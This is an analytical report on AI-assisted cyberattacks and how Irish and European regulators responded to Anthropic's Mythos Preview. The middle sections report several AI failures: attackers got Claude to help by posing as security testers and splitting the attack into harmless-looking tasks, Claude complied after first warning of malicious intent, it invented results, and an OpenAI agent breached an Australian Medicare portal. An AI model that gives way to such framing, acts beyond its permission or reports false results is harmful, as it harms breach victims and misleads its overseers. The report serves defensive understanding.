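Staff have to deal with the volume of flaws as well as the speed. Suppose 100 new flaws a week affect a company's systems and its staff can fix 60. The backlog grows by 40 a week and reaches 2,080 after a year. If staff always fix the oldest flaw first, one that arrives at the end of that year will wait about 35 weeks.

Ranking the flaws by severity changes which ones are in the backlog, but not its size. How much this helps depends on how good the ratings are. To illustrate with Garrity's figures, suppose the maintainers are right that 51 of every 100 new flaws are serious, and the model labels 92 as serious, including all 51.

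| How staff choose what to fix | Open after a year | Serious flaws among them |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 2,080 | about 1,060 |
| Ranking by the model's labels | 2,080 | about 920 |
| Ranking by accurate labels | 2,080 | 0 |

With accurate labels, the staff can fix all 51 serious flaws each week, plus nine minor ones. But the model labels 92 flaws as serious when the staff can fix 60, and the company ends the year only slightly better off than if it had not ranked them at all. A company with a backlog may therefore gain more from checking severity than from finding additional flaws.

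The zero in the last row is too low. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), Rocky Giglio of Cloud Security Pros warned that fixing only the highest-rated flaws leaves lesser ones that attackers may be able to combine using AI. A serious flaw on a server behind a protective filter may also be less urgent than a milder one on a machine that anyone on the internet can reach.

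But attackers use only a small fraction of all flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws with new evidence of exploitation was 1.4% of the number published, according to Garrity (2026) in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. At that rate, attackers would use one or two of the company's 100 new flaws each week. Nobody can reliably pick those out in advance, but a company that moves a flaw to the top of its list as soon as attacks begin can do much better than the table suggests.

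### Whether defenders are gaining

Mozilla is optimistic in *The zero-days are numbered*. It argues that attackers have had the upper hand because they could spend months of expert work on finding a single flaw that automated tools had missed. If a machine can find everything an expert can, the software's maker can also find those flaws without months of expert work, and their number is finite. Mozilla had seen no flaw from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher could not have found. It saw a risk that AI-written code would become too complex for people to understand, in which case new flaws could appear as fast as old ones disappear.

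Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to win eventually, after a difficult transition. They cite fuzzing as a precedent, in which a tool feeds a program millions of random inputs until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzing would help attackers, and it did, but it is now a standard defensive method.

Both arguments are weaker for a volunteer project with one maintainer, or for a factory machine that nobody has updated in years.

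In May, the security industry was more concerned with checking and patching flaws than with finding them. Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported that practitioners were calmer than governments. One researcher with early access to Mythos said AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months if not years, and that the hard part was validating, prioritising and fixing them without breaking systems. Isaac Evans, head of the security firm Semgrep, called the model a real advance but thought the reaction went beyond the evidence. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, said most threats still did not rely on AI.

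This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview changed everything in April, but it is less reassuring about defenders, because checking and patching slow only them down. The researcher Reuters quoted also said Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, so using it takes less expertise.

Much of the data on how long flaws stay open to attack predates Mythos, and it shows that defenders were already falling behind before Anthropic announced the model. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that attackers most often got in by exploiting a vulnerability, in 31% of breaches. The median time to patch was longer than the previous year's 32 days. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under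 attack, and they had nearly 50% more of these flaws to patch in 2025. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71.

Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. That rise may explain part of the fall in the median, because when more of the known flaws are new, more of the flaws that attackers use will also be new.

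Attackers do not seem especially drawn to flaws found by AI. Of the 1,061 that Garrity traced, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. The 14 include only one of the 126 Glasswing findings with a published CVE, a flaw in the website software Ghost.

Exposure windows had probably grown by mid-2026, mainly because companies patched more slowly and attackers moved somewhat faster, but there was no clear jump after Mythos. The data end in June, before open-weight models had reached a level similar to Mythos, so they don't cover what happens once any attacker can turn a patch into an exploit within a day.

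### What this asks of an Irish company

SecurityScorecard's *Europe's Top 100 Financial Institutions* (2025) covers the year to March 2025, so it describes the banks before Mythos. In that year, 7% of the institutions suffered a direct breach, and 96% had at least one supplier that suffered one, up from 78% in the previous survey. The Irish Times linked the survey to Mythos in April 2026 and called it new, though it had come out in June 2025.

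The survey placed Ireland among the three countries with the highest share of C grades or below, but this is weak evidence. The survey gives no Irish percentage, and only 13 of the 100 institutions got such a grade, so a single bank could move a small country up or down the ranking. The overall share of 13% was also well below the 31% for European companies in general.

The grades also did not distinguish very well between institutions in the survey that were breached and those that were not. SecurityScorecard stresses that 94% of A-rated institutions avoided a breach, but so did 93% of all institutions. The claim that C-rated firms are about five times as likely to suffer a breach comes from the company's general rating scale. SecurityScorecard sells such ratings and supplier-monitoring services, so it has an interest in both findings.

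The 96% also sounds worse than it is, because it counts banks with a breached supplier whether or not the bank itself lost anything. A security expert at a British bank told Computer Weekly that they would have expected 100%. Still, a bank with hundreds of suppliers cannot protect itself just by patching its own computers.

A company first needs a list of its systems that records each one's version, who is responsible for it, and whether it can be reached from the internet. The list should also cover components inside other products, since a company may well depend on some it never chose. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one such component, wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website.

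Garrity points to a US government directive that calls for patching in as little as three days where the risk is highest, such as when attacks have already begun. The directive does not bind Irish companies, but it is a useful target for their internet-facing systems. Automatic updates can handle most office computers, which leaves staff more time to test patches for systems the business depends on. A small firm's website needs patching too, since content management systems such as WordPress accounted for a third of the flaws newly confirmed as exploited in the first half of 2026.

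Patching faster is not enough. Jason Lewkowicz of the Dublin-based consultancy Accenture told Alspach that clients had at first put about 80% of their effort into patching faster, but now put about 80% into rethinking their whole approach. A company that writes its own software can also look for flaws without access to Mythos. Carlini and colleagues expected publicly available models to find many hundreds of flaws in companies that had never used such tools.

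Old software is harder to fix because there may be nobody left to write a patch. The company can replace it, disconnect it from the internet, or limit which other machines can reach it. Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on a patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, tightening default settings, and keeping detailed logs.

Many smaller firms leave all this to an outside IT provider, and an attacker who breaks into the provider may be able to reach its customers too. TechInformed's *Anthropic's Mythos rollout turns patch speed into a board test* suggests asking suppliers who is responsible for a fix, what workaround exists in the meantime, which systems are exposed, and how the customer can verify that the risk has fallen. It is better to write the answers into the contract than to ask for them during an attack. EU law already makes parts of this compulsory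 for banks and some other organisations.

Finally, a company needs a plan for attacks that succeed. Attackers had used nearly a quarter of the exploited flaws in Garrity's data by the day those flaws were published, so even immediate patching would have come too late for some victims. Kaiser told Reuters that some ransomware attacks now take less than an hour, which leaves little time to decide who may shut down the network. A company should also keep a backup off its main network, where an intruder cannot reach it, and practise restoring from it.

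## Recorded attacks and what they mean for the public

Criminals and government hackers were using AI in real attacks well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. How much investigators can learn about an attack depends on what the attackers leave behind. An AI company can read the requests attackers sent to its models, and a security firm may recover files from their computers, but sometimes the only evidence is a program the attackers wrote. The three best-known cases rest on different kinds of evidence, some much better than others.

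### Three attacks with traces of AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value.

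People chose the targets and decided when to move from mapping a network to attacking it, whether to use the passwords Claude had collected, and which data to take. They got Claude to cooperate by telling it that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Even with ten minutes of review per hour of machine work, one person could supervise about six intrusions at once. But Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

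Anthropic knows all this from its own records, which showed thousands of requests arriving at several per second, too fast for a person. But it named no victims and published no technical traces that other defenders could look for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted that some security experts were sceptical. The general picture, in which AI did most of the work under human direction, is more reliable than the exact percentage.

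The evidence is better for a series of intrusions into Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, because the company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attackers' own material. Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, helped examine the material about a water utility in Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* says Claude carried out most of the technical work in that intrusion. The attackers also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

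According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI tools did the vast majority of the technical work, including adapting exploits and collecting passwords, though the attackers broke into several of the organisations manually. The attackers took over the water utility's office computers but failed to reach the systems that control its equipment. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* relays Gambit's finding that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, which supports the claim that somebody misused Claude, but not every detail of Gambit's report.

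The scale of the theft is less certain. Live Science reported that the attackers breached nine agencies and took 195 million identities and tax records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the total must include duplicates, companies or people who have died. SC Media reported that the tax authority and the electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. Barrientos, in *Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Breach Multiple Government Agencies*, describes a lone hacker, whereas Live Science describes a small group. If a group was responsible, the case does not prove what one person can now do.

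The third case is the most relevant to ordinary crime. On 11 May 2026, Google announced that it had disrupted a plan by several criminals to attack many organisations through a zero-day flaw. The flaw let an attacker who had a valid username and password skip two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity at login, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes had probably interfered with the exploit.

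Google had no record of the criminals' requests to a model, so it inferred the use of AI from the exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) cites textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google bases that second conclusion partly on the type of flaw. A programmer of the attacked software had written in an exception that contradicted the login rules, and language models are better at noticing such contradictions than tools that look for crashes. People chose the target and planned the campaign.

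The criminals almost certainly did not use Mythos, although OECD's *Google Blocks AI-Driven Cyberattack Exploiting Zero-Day Vulnerability* says they did. The OECD summary is AI-generated and gives no evidence for naming Mythos. Google's report names no model and says only that Google does not believe the criminals used its Gemini. O'Brien (2026), in *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*, reported that Google thought the model was most likely neither Gemini nor Claude Mythos.

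### What criminals have done with ordinary models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Three of them show how far AI had spread beyond governments.

| Attackers | What AI did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-extortion collective | Explored networks, wrote and ran scripts to take data | Set goals, sold data and demanded payment | More than a terabyte from one technology provider; data on about 200 customers of a software company |
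| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Ran parallel agents that looked for ways in and tested them | Set the limits of each attack and demanded money | 26 gigabytes from one victim; attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days |
| A French-speaking political activist | Managed sub-agents, helped write an exploit and built a search engine for stolen data | Chose political targets and published people's details | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

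In one case, the ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

All these attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are on general sale. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable. It has a commercial interest in that finding and can only report the misuse it detects, but it can see more of how its models are used than anyone else. The Russian-speaking extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

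Since at least early 2026, criminals have had AI that can carry out much of an intrusion. There is no good public evidence that they have had Mythos Preview. Anthropic's cases end in August, about three months before an open-weight model of similar ability appeared. No AI company keeps records of what people do with models they run on their own computers, so later cases may be harder to find.

Anthropic also argues that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. They relied mostly on stolen passwords, phishing and systems without the latest patches. This is broadly right, but the activist took over at least four websites using a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress. The flaw was of a familiar kind, but website owners would have had no patch for it.

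### Why counts of AI attacks are weak evidence

The number of reported AI attacks is an imperfect test of the explainer's thesis because it depends heavily on who is looking and how they divide up events. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) and OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) are separate entries in the same database, although they cover parts of one campaign. Google's zero-day case also has two entries. The second, OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), does not mention Mythos. Counting entries would give four attacks instead of two.

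Figures from AI companies cover only the misuse that the companies detect. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. This does not show what share of attacks involve AI, or how many of the 560 accounts were used to harm anybody. The number of bans can also rise because detection improves.

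Counts of AI-assisted attacks can also be too low. Google recognised AI in the zero-day case partly because the criminals had left the model's explanatory notes in the program, which more careful criminals would delete. A victim who finds only encrypted files may never learn whether a person or a model chose the commands.

Some reported cases were not crimes. The security company ESET announced in 2025 that it had discovered PromptLock, ransomware that used a language model to write its own scripts. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as an academic prototype.

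Break-ins by AI agents with no criminal behind them also need to be counted separately. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in November. The country's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A patient may lose as much privacy as in a criminal attack, but nobody is trying to sell the data or collect a ransom, and the company that runs the agent can stop it. Such cases are evidence about how well AI companies control their models, but they provide little evidence about whether criminals are becoming more dangerous.

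### How AI changes the economics of crime

Because counts are unreliable, it helps to work out how AI should affect a criminal's costs. Suppose breaking into a network and taking control of it takes 20 hours of expert work at $100 an hour, or $2,000. Buying a stolen password, negotiating with the victim and laundering the money cost another $1,000. If one victim in ten pays, the criminal needs an average ransom of more than $30,000 to make a profit.

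If AI cuts the cost of the technical work from $2,000 to $200, the total cost falls to $1,200 and the criminal breaks even at a ransom of $12,000. The technical work is now 90% cheaper, but the break-even ransom has fallen by only 60% because AI has not reduced the other costs. Even if the technical work were free, the break-even ransom would still be $10,000.

The effect on the number of attacks may be larger. A specialist can carry out two such attacks in a 40-hour week. If each needs only two hours of supervision, the same person can carry out 20, until negotiating with victims becomes the limit. Criminals can also get the computing free. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give software paid access to an AI model, so the keys' owners paid for it.

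Anthropic expects costs to fall while the potential payoff stays largely unchanged, which would make "previously marginal targets viable". But the payoff could fall too. If better backups meant that only one victim in 20 paid, the break-even ransom in the example would return to $24,000. A larger supply of stolen card numbers might also lower their price.

### Attacks in Ireland

Ireland's benchmark for serious public harm from a cyberattack is the ransomware attack on the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health service. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE commissioned from the consultancy PwC, reconstructs what happened. On 18 March 2021, someone at the HSE opened a malicious spreadsheet sent by email. The attackers spent eight weeks moving through the network, then set off the ransomware on 14 May. The HSE responded by switching off all its IT systems.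 Hospitals cancelled appointments, and staff went back to pen and paper.

The attackers released a decryption key within a week, but the HSE needed until September to restore almost all of its systems. It later contacted about 90,000 people whose data the attackers had taken.

No evidence ties AI to this attack. PwC traced it to an email and common hacking tools, and it happened 18 months before ChatGPT's release. It shows how much harm criminals could do without AI to a poorly prepared victim. Antivirus software had detected hacking tools on the first infected computer on 31 March, but the HSE had set it to monitor, not block. A three-hour attack would have given staff less time to respond, but they did not stop this one in eight weeks.

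The suspected attack on SuperValu, a supermarket chain owned by the Irish company Musgrave, was much smaller. It affected 13 stores in November 2026 and involved one brand of refrigeration equipment, according to Connaught Telegraph's *SuperValu stores affected by suspected cyberattack* (2026). The stores threw away a large amount of fresh food and took chilled and frozen products off sale. Musgrave said the products still on sale had been kept at safe temperatures.

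The Irish Times' *Supervalu removes frozen and chilled food from shelves at 13 stores* (2026) connected the incident with a similar attack the month before, in which criminals remotely raised the temperature of hundreds of fridges in French supermarkets. Neither newspaper linked AI to the Irish attack or named a culprit. The attack came seven months after the Mythos announcement, but the timing is not evidence of a connection. A weakness in one brand's remote controls would explain why 13 stores were affected at the same time, and people could exploit such a weakness without AI.

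The attack still affected public debate. The next day, the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, called "almost daily" cyberattacks very worrying, according to The Irish Times' *‘Almost daily’ cyberattacks are ‘very, very worrying’, warns Taoiseach* (2026). The Irish Times' *Cyberattacks* (2026) told businesses to expect an attack at some point. Healy (2026), in *Ireland is facing a cyber winter with little sign of a thaw*, argued that recent attacks showed how costly Ireland's reliance on digital systems could be. Frequent attacks are a good reason to prepare, whether or not they involve AI, but they don't show that AI has made attacks more frequent.

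### The case against expecting a new level of crime

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that the most dangerous attackers have little to gain from Mythos. Leading cyber powers such as Russia, China and the United States have probably had similar abilities for years, at higher cost. The best criminal gangs, most of them Russian-speaking, already have the skills they need. Both groups succeed so often that AI mainly makes their work cheaper. It would mainly help countries and criminals that have lacked the resources to attack.

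This argument gives more reason to doubt a catastrophe than to doubt a crime wave. Lewis expects a surge in cybercrime because more criminals will be able to find and use flaws faster than defenders can fix them. He is also concerned about banks, which are better protected than most but may have undiscovered flaws. That the strongest attackers gain least is little comfort to a small business or a school, because those attackers may never have been interested in such targets.

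Anthropic's cases partly support Lewis. One ShinyHunters affiliate ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys, yet left their own server's address and login details exposed. This person seems to have attempted more than they had the skill to do well. But the same report suggests that strong attackers gain more than Lewis allows. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware, and then to rewrite the malware until those products no longer detected it. Defenders used to slow such groups by publishing ways to recognise their tools. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the rewritten malware worked, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

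In *AI is making cybercrime faster, not smarter*, O Brien reports that George Foley, the spokesperson for ESET's Irish branch, said AI "doesn't magically break into networks". Attackers still depend on weak passwords, excessive access, missing patches and people who click on the wrong link, and AI helps them exploit these weaknesses faster. Most of Anthropic's cases fit this description. Google's zero-day case fits it less well, because AI probably helped to find a weakness that nobody knew about. Foley accepts that speed itself matters, because it shortens the time between attempting an attack and doing damage. ESET sells security products, so it has no obvious reason to play down the threat.

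Emmet Ryan (2026) is more dismissive in *Panic over cyberattacks plays straight into the hands of those behind them*, accepting that hostile actors could black out Ireland but arguing that it is not worth their time and that the weather is a bigger risk. Recent experience supports Ryan's view on electricity. Storm Éowyn cut power to 768,000 Irish homes, farms and businesses in January 2025, and no cyberattack on Ireland has caused a comparable outage. Criminals also have little reason to cause a blackout if nobody will pay to end it.

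The argument that an attack is not worth the effort because it takes skilled people weeks gets weaker every year as AI gets cheaper. A state that wants disruption does not need a ransom either. The comparison with the weather also works less well for harms that storms do not cause, such as the copying of medical records. Ryan is probably right about panic, though, because a frightened company may pay too quickly, or spend money on exotic threats before it has made a backup. In December, an Irish Times editorial took the opposite line to the paper's columnist and called for a response to the AI threat. The two positions are compatible if the response consists mainly of ordinary precautions.

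### What a member of the public faces

For most people, the most likely consequence is fraud that uses their real personal information. Google observed attackers using AI to research organisations and write phishing messages aimed at particular employees, and the same method works on customers once a company has lost their data. A ShinyHunters affiliate ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, with the owners' personal details and a map of their addresses. The shop also offered a French dataset of about 400,000 telecoms customers that included bank account numbers, so a caller who knows someone's address and account number may be a criminal.

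A familiar voice doesn't prove identity either. Google found videos from a pro-Russian propaganda campaign that seemed to use AI to imitate real journalists' voices. That was political deception, but a criminal could use a cloned voice to pose as a relative or a manager. The ShinyHunters affiliates tricked employees into giving them access over the phone, though Anthropic does not say they used cloned voices.

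Google also examined PromptSpy, malicious software for Android phones that sends a description of the screen to a Gemini model and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. PromptSpy can also place an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button so that pressing the button does nothing. Google found no apps containing PromptSpy in its official store.

The precautions with the best support are mostly old ones:

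- **Use passkeys where a website offers them.** A passkey is a pair of matching digital keys, one on the person's device and one with the website. According to ICAEW's *Cyber* (2026), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now prefers them to passwords. They resist phishing because a person cannot hand one over by mistake.
- **Use a different password for every other account, with two-factor authentication.** In Google's zero-day case, the flaw defeated the second check but was useless without a valid password, so a password that criminals had not stolen would still have kept them out.
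- **Install updates promptly, and get apps from official stores.** Attackers use known flaws far more often than zero-days. Official stores are not perfect, but they remove many malicious apps.
- **End an unexpected call about money and ring back on a known number.** This works however convincing the voice is, because it does not depend on spotting a fake.

None of these measures protects data that a hospital, shop or government department already holds. Passkeys also don't help if malware steals the token that keeps a person logged in. People can limit the damage by giving companies less information, checking their bank statements and treating any message about a recent breach with suspicion, since criminals may have sent it.

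Individuals can do even less about lost services. During the HSE attack, patients' care depended on whether their hospital could work without computers. Someone with a serious condition may benefit from keeping a paper list of their medicines, allergies and appointments.

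## How regulators and the Irish State assessed the threat

The fourth claim is that the rules banks and hospitals have to follow, and the authorities that enforce them, are not enough to keep the data those organisations hold safe. Irish and European authorities published a series of assessments between April and December 2026. Their views could be strong evidence, because supervisors can see material that outsiders cannot, such as inspection reports on individual banks. But much of what they published about AI drew on public material, mainly Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview and AISI's tests.

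### The Irish NCSC in April

On 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that defenders had the advantage "at present". Large technology companies had the model and were using it to fix software that critical infrastructure runs on. The NCSC had no indication that attackers had a comparable tool for finding flaws autonomously. It expected more flaws to become public over the coming months, which would be hardest on organisations with old systems that might be impossible to patch. It advised organisations to review their lists of equipment and software, prioritise patching and find out where they relied on unsupported products.

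The director, Richard Browne, told an Oireachtas committee the next day that the technical frontier was "leaping ahead every week" and that managing cyber risks to society was becoming "far more dynamic than we might like". The Irish Examiner identified it as the AI committee, while other coverage named the communications committee.

The Irish NCSC knew about Mythos Preview's abilities only from what Anthropic had published. Its view of attackers presumably drew on its own monitoring and on information from foreign partners, but "no indication" means only that nobody had noticed such a tool. The zero-day case that Google announced four weeks later falls short of what the Irish NCSC had in mind, but it shows that attackers could get useful help from AI without Mythos Preview.

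The defenders' advantage also depended on attackers not having a similar model and on users installing the patches that technology companies produced. Even Anthropic did not expect attackers to lack such a model for long. Nobody in Project Glasswing could make users install the patches, and the Irish NCSC's warning about old systems suggests that it did not assume that they would.

### The Central Bank of Ireland

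The Central Bank of Ireland supervises much of the country's financial sector and reviews the sector's stability twice a year. It published its first review of 2026 on 27 May, the day before the explainer. One of the 14 slides for the launch covered cyber risk (Central Bank of Ireland, 2026). The bank described AI-enabled threats as "systemic, borderless" and able to spread rapidly between sectors, particularly through suppliers that many firms share. It noted that AI was also a defence, since AI companies had released tools for detecting flaws. It concluded that financial firms had to keep strengthening their operational resilience, the ability to keep services running through an attack or an IT failure.

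The only chart on the slide uses data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It plots how long a human expert would need for the tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. This measures AI's general ability to do long tasks, so it doesn't show how often criminals attack Irish banks or how well the banks cope. For bad loans and bank capital, by contrast, the slides use figures that banks report to their supervisors. The Central Bank's view on AI and cyber risk was therefore a judgement, supported by public data on a related subject.

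The governor, Gabriel Makhlouf (2026), briefly addressed the subject in *Publication of the Financial Stability Review 2026:1*. He said the financial system had improved its operational resilience in recent years, but expected that it would have to keep adapting. The Central Bank's main policy decision that day was to keep the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks hold against losses, at 1.5%. The buffer can help banks absorb losses from an attack but cannot restore a payment system.

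The Central Bank was worried about cyberattacks well before Mythos. In February 2025, The Irish Times (2025) reported that the Central Bank had raised its rating of the risk of cyberattacks and major IT outages to "severe", because firms increasingly relied on outside companies for technical support. In its supervisory outlook for 2026, the Central Bank again listed cyber among the main risks and saw "no cause for complacency", according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026). An Irish bank that took these warnings seriously would already have been doing much of what authorities recommended after April.

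In its second review, on 19 November, the Central Bank linked AI more directly to the worsening of cyber threats. In May it had described cyber risks as intensifying "amid" rapid developments in AI. By November, according to The Dublin Channel's *Central Bank warns global risks to Irish financial system are rising*, it held that advances in AI models had made cyber threats more sophisticated, larger and faster.

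Even then, the Central Bank gave more prominence to the danger from AI share prices than to cyberattacks, and The Irish Times' *Central Bank warns on AI stock risks to Ireland as Anthropic floats* (2026) led with that danger. Ireland is particularly exposed to a fall in those shares because it relies heavily on large technology companies for tax revenue and jobs.

### What DORA requires of banks

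DORA has applied since January 2025. It is an EU regulation, so it binds financial firms directly, without the Oireachtas having to pass a law. Its main duties are as follows:

- **Managing risk:** A firm's board has to approve a framework for managing technology risk, which must cover detecting threats and responding to incidents.
- **Reporting:** The firm has to report major technology incidents to its supervisor.
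- **Testing:** It has to test its systems regularly. Firms that the authorities select also have to undergo a realistic simulated attack at least every three years.
- **Suppliers:** It has to keep a register of its technology suppliers and put certain terms into their contracts. EU authorities also oversee the suppliers that they have designated as critical.

None of these duties mentions a particular kind of attacker, so DORA covers attacks by AI as fully as attacks by people. Its weakness is more likely to be that it requires simulated attacks only once every three years, which may be too rarely to keep up with AI. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the length would grow about 200-fold in three years, and a bank that tested no more often than required would be relying on an outdated result.

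### The ECB's letter of 7 July

The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, including AIB and Bank of Ireland. In May it told banks that lack of access to Mythos was no excuse. It also expected them to plan on the assumption that attackers would have comparable tools, whether or not the banks did, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*. Nobody had publicly shown an attacker using Mythos against a European institution.

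The ECB called banks to an urgent meeting in late May. On 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, sent the ECB's demands in a letter to the chief executives of the large banks. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) described AI as causing a long-term shift that did not depend on any single tool. She wrote that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of existing risks but did not create entirely new ones.

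The letter applied the duties in DORA to AI-enabled attacks without changing the law. It gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan, which had to cover six areas and set out specific measures, resources, responsibilities and deadlines.

| Area | Examples of what banks should consider |
|---|---|
| Exposed systems | List all software, including open-source components; keep as little as possible reachable from the internet and protect that first |
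| Patching | Prepare for larger and more frequent batches of patches; speed up approval of urgent ones; write this into suppliers' contracts |
| Monitoring | Watch logs and network traffic more closely for signs of an intruder |
| Management and suppliers | Check that budgets and staffing are sufficient, and that suppliers are ready for faster patching |
| Several layers of defence | Assume that attackers will get past the outer defences; divide up the network; replace or shield unsupported systems |
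| Recovery | Rehearse fast attacks, ransomware and the loss of a cloud service; share information with other banks |

Buch also told banks to promptly address weaknesses the ECB had already found, for example during on-site inspections and a 2024 cyber resilience test. This part of the letter has the firmest basis, because supervisors had themselves examined the banks and known weaknesses matter however capable Mythos is. The letter does not specify how many weaknesses remained unresolved or how serious they were.

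The ECB postponed its annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up banks' staff. It was also willing to adjust other work, such as inspections, case by case. That could include giving a bank more time to fix older problems unrelated to the six areas. Postponing the questionnaire makes sense if the people who fill it in are also needed for patching, but supervisors will get their regular data on banks' technology risk five months later, in a year when that risk is changing quickly. The action plans make up for some of the missing data, but they only describe what banks intend to do.

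The letter sets no maximum time for installing a patch. The Next Web took the ECB's position to imply that banks should patch critical systems within days or hours, rather than the weeks they were used to, but the measures in the letter's annex are only suggestions "for consideration". A bank could therefore submit a good plan on time and still patch slowly. Much depends on each bank's supervisory team, which has to discuss the plan with the bank and monitor its progress.

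The ECB also promised to compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. It did not promise to publish those conclusions, so the public may never learn how the Irish banks did. On 16 November, the ECB published a special feature on AI and cyber risk among its financial stability publications (Wendelborn 2026, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*). The feature shows that the subject has become part of the ECB's regular analysis, but it does not show whether banks have carried out their plans.

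### Why the European Systemic Risk Board expected attackers to gain

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole, issued a formal warning about frontier models. The warning was dated 25 June and published on the same day as the ECB's letter. According to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), its board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June.

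In the ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), the board accepted that AI would also help defenders, but expected those benefits to arrive gradually over the next few years. It thought attackers were likely to gain more in the short to medium term. The report behind the warning, the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), calls the attackers' advantage over that period "decisive". It forecasts that defence will benefit more in the longer run, as it has from earlier technologies.

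An improvement in AI helps attackers sooner than banks, even if both have equally good models, because a bank has to test patches and wait for its suppliers before it benefits.

Financial firms have to follow set procedures for testing and approving changes to their systems. The ESRB's report points out that these procedures prevent accidents but also slow urgent fixes. If many critical patches arrive at once, a bank has to choose between leaving known flaws open and installing patches it has not tested properly. The second choice is dangerous too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused failures that cost the 500 largest American companies an estimated $5 billion or more, with no attacker involved. Removing the procedures would therefore be a mistake, but a faster route for the most urgent patches, as the ECB suggested, might help.

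The ESRB is most concerned about many institutions being hit at the same time. According to its report, financial stability relies on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly overlap can become likely. Suppose each of 100 banks independently has a 1% chance of a serious disruption in a given month. The chance that five or more have one in the same month is about 0.3%. If cheaper attacks triple each bank's risk to 3%, that chance rises more than fiftyfold, to about 18%.

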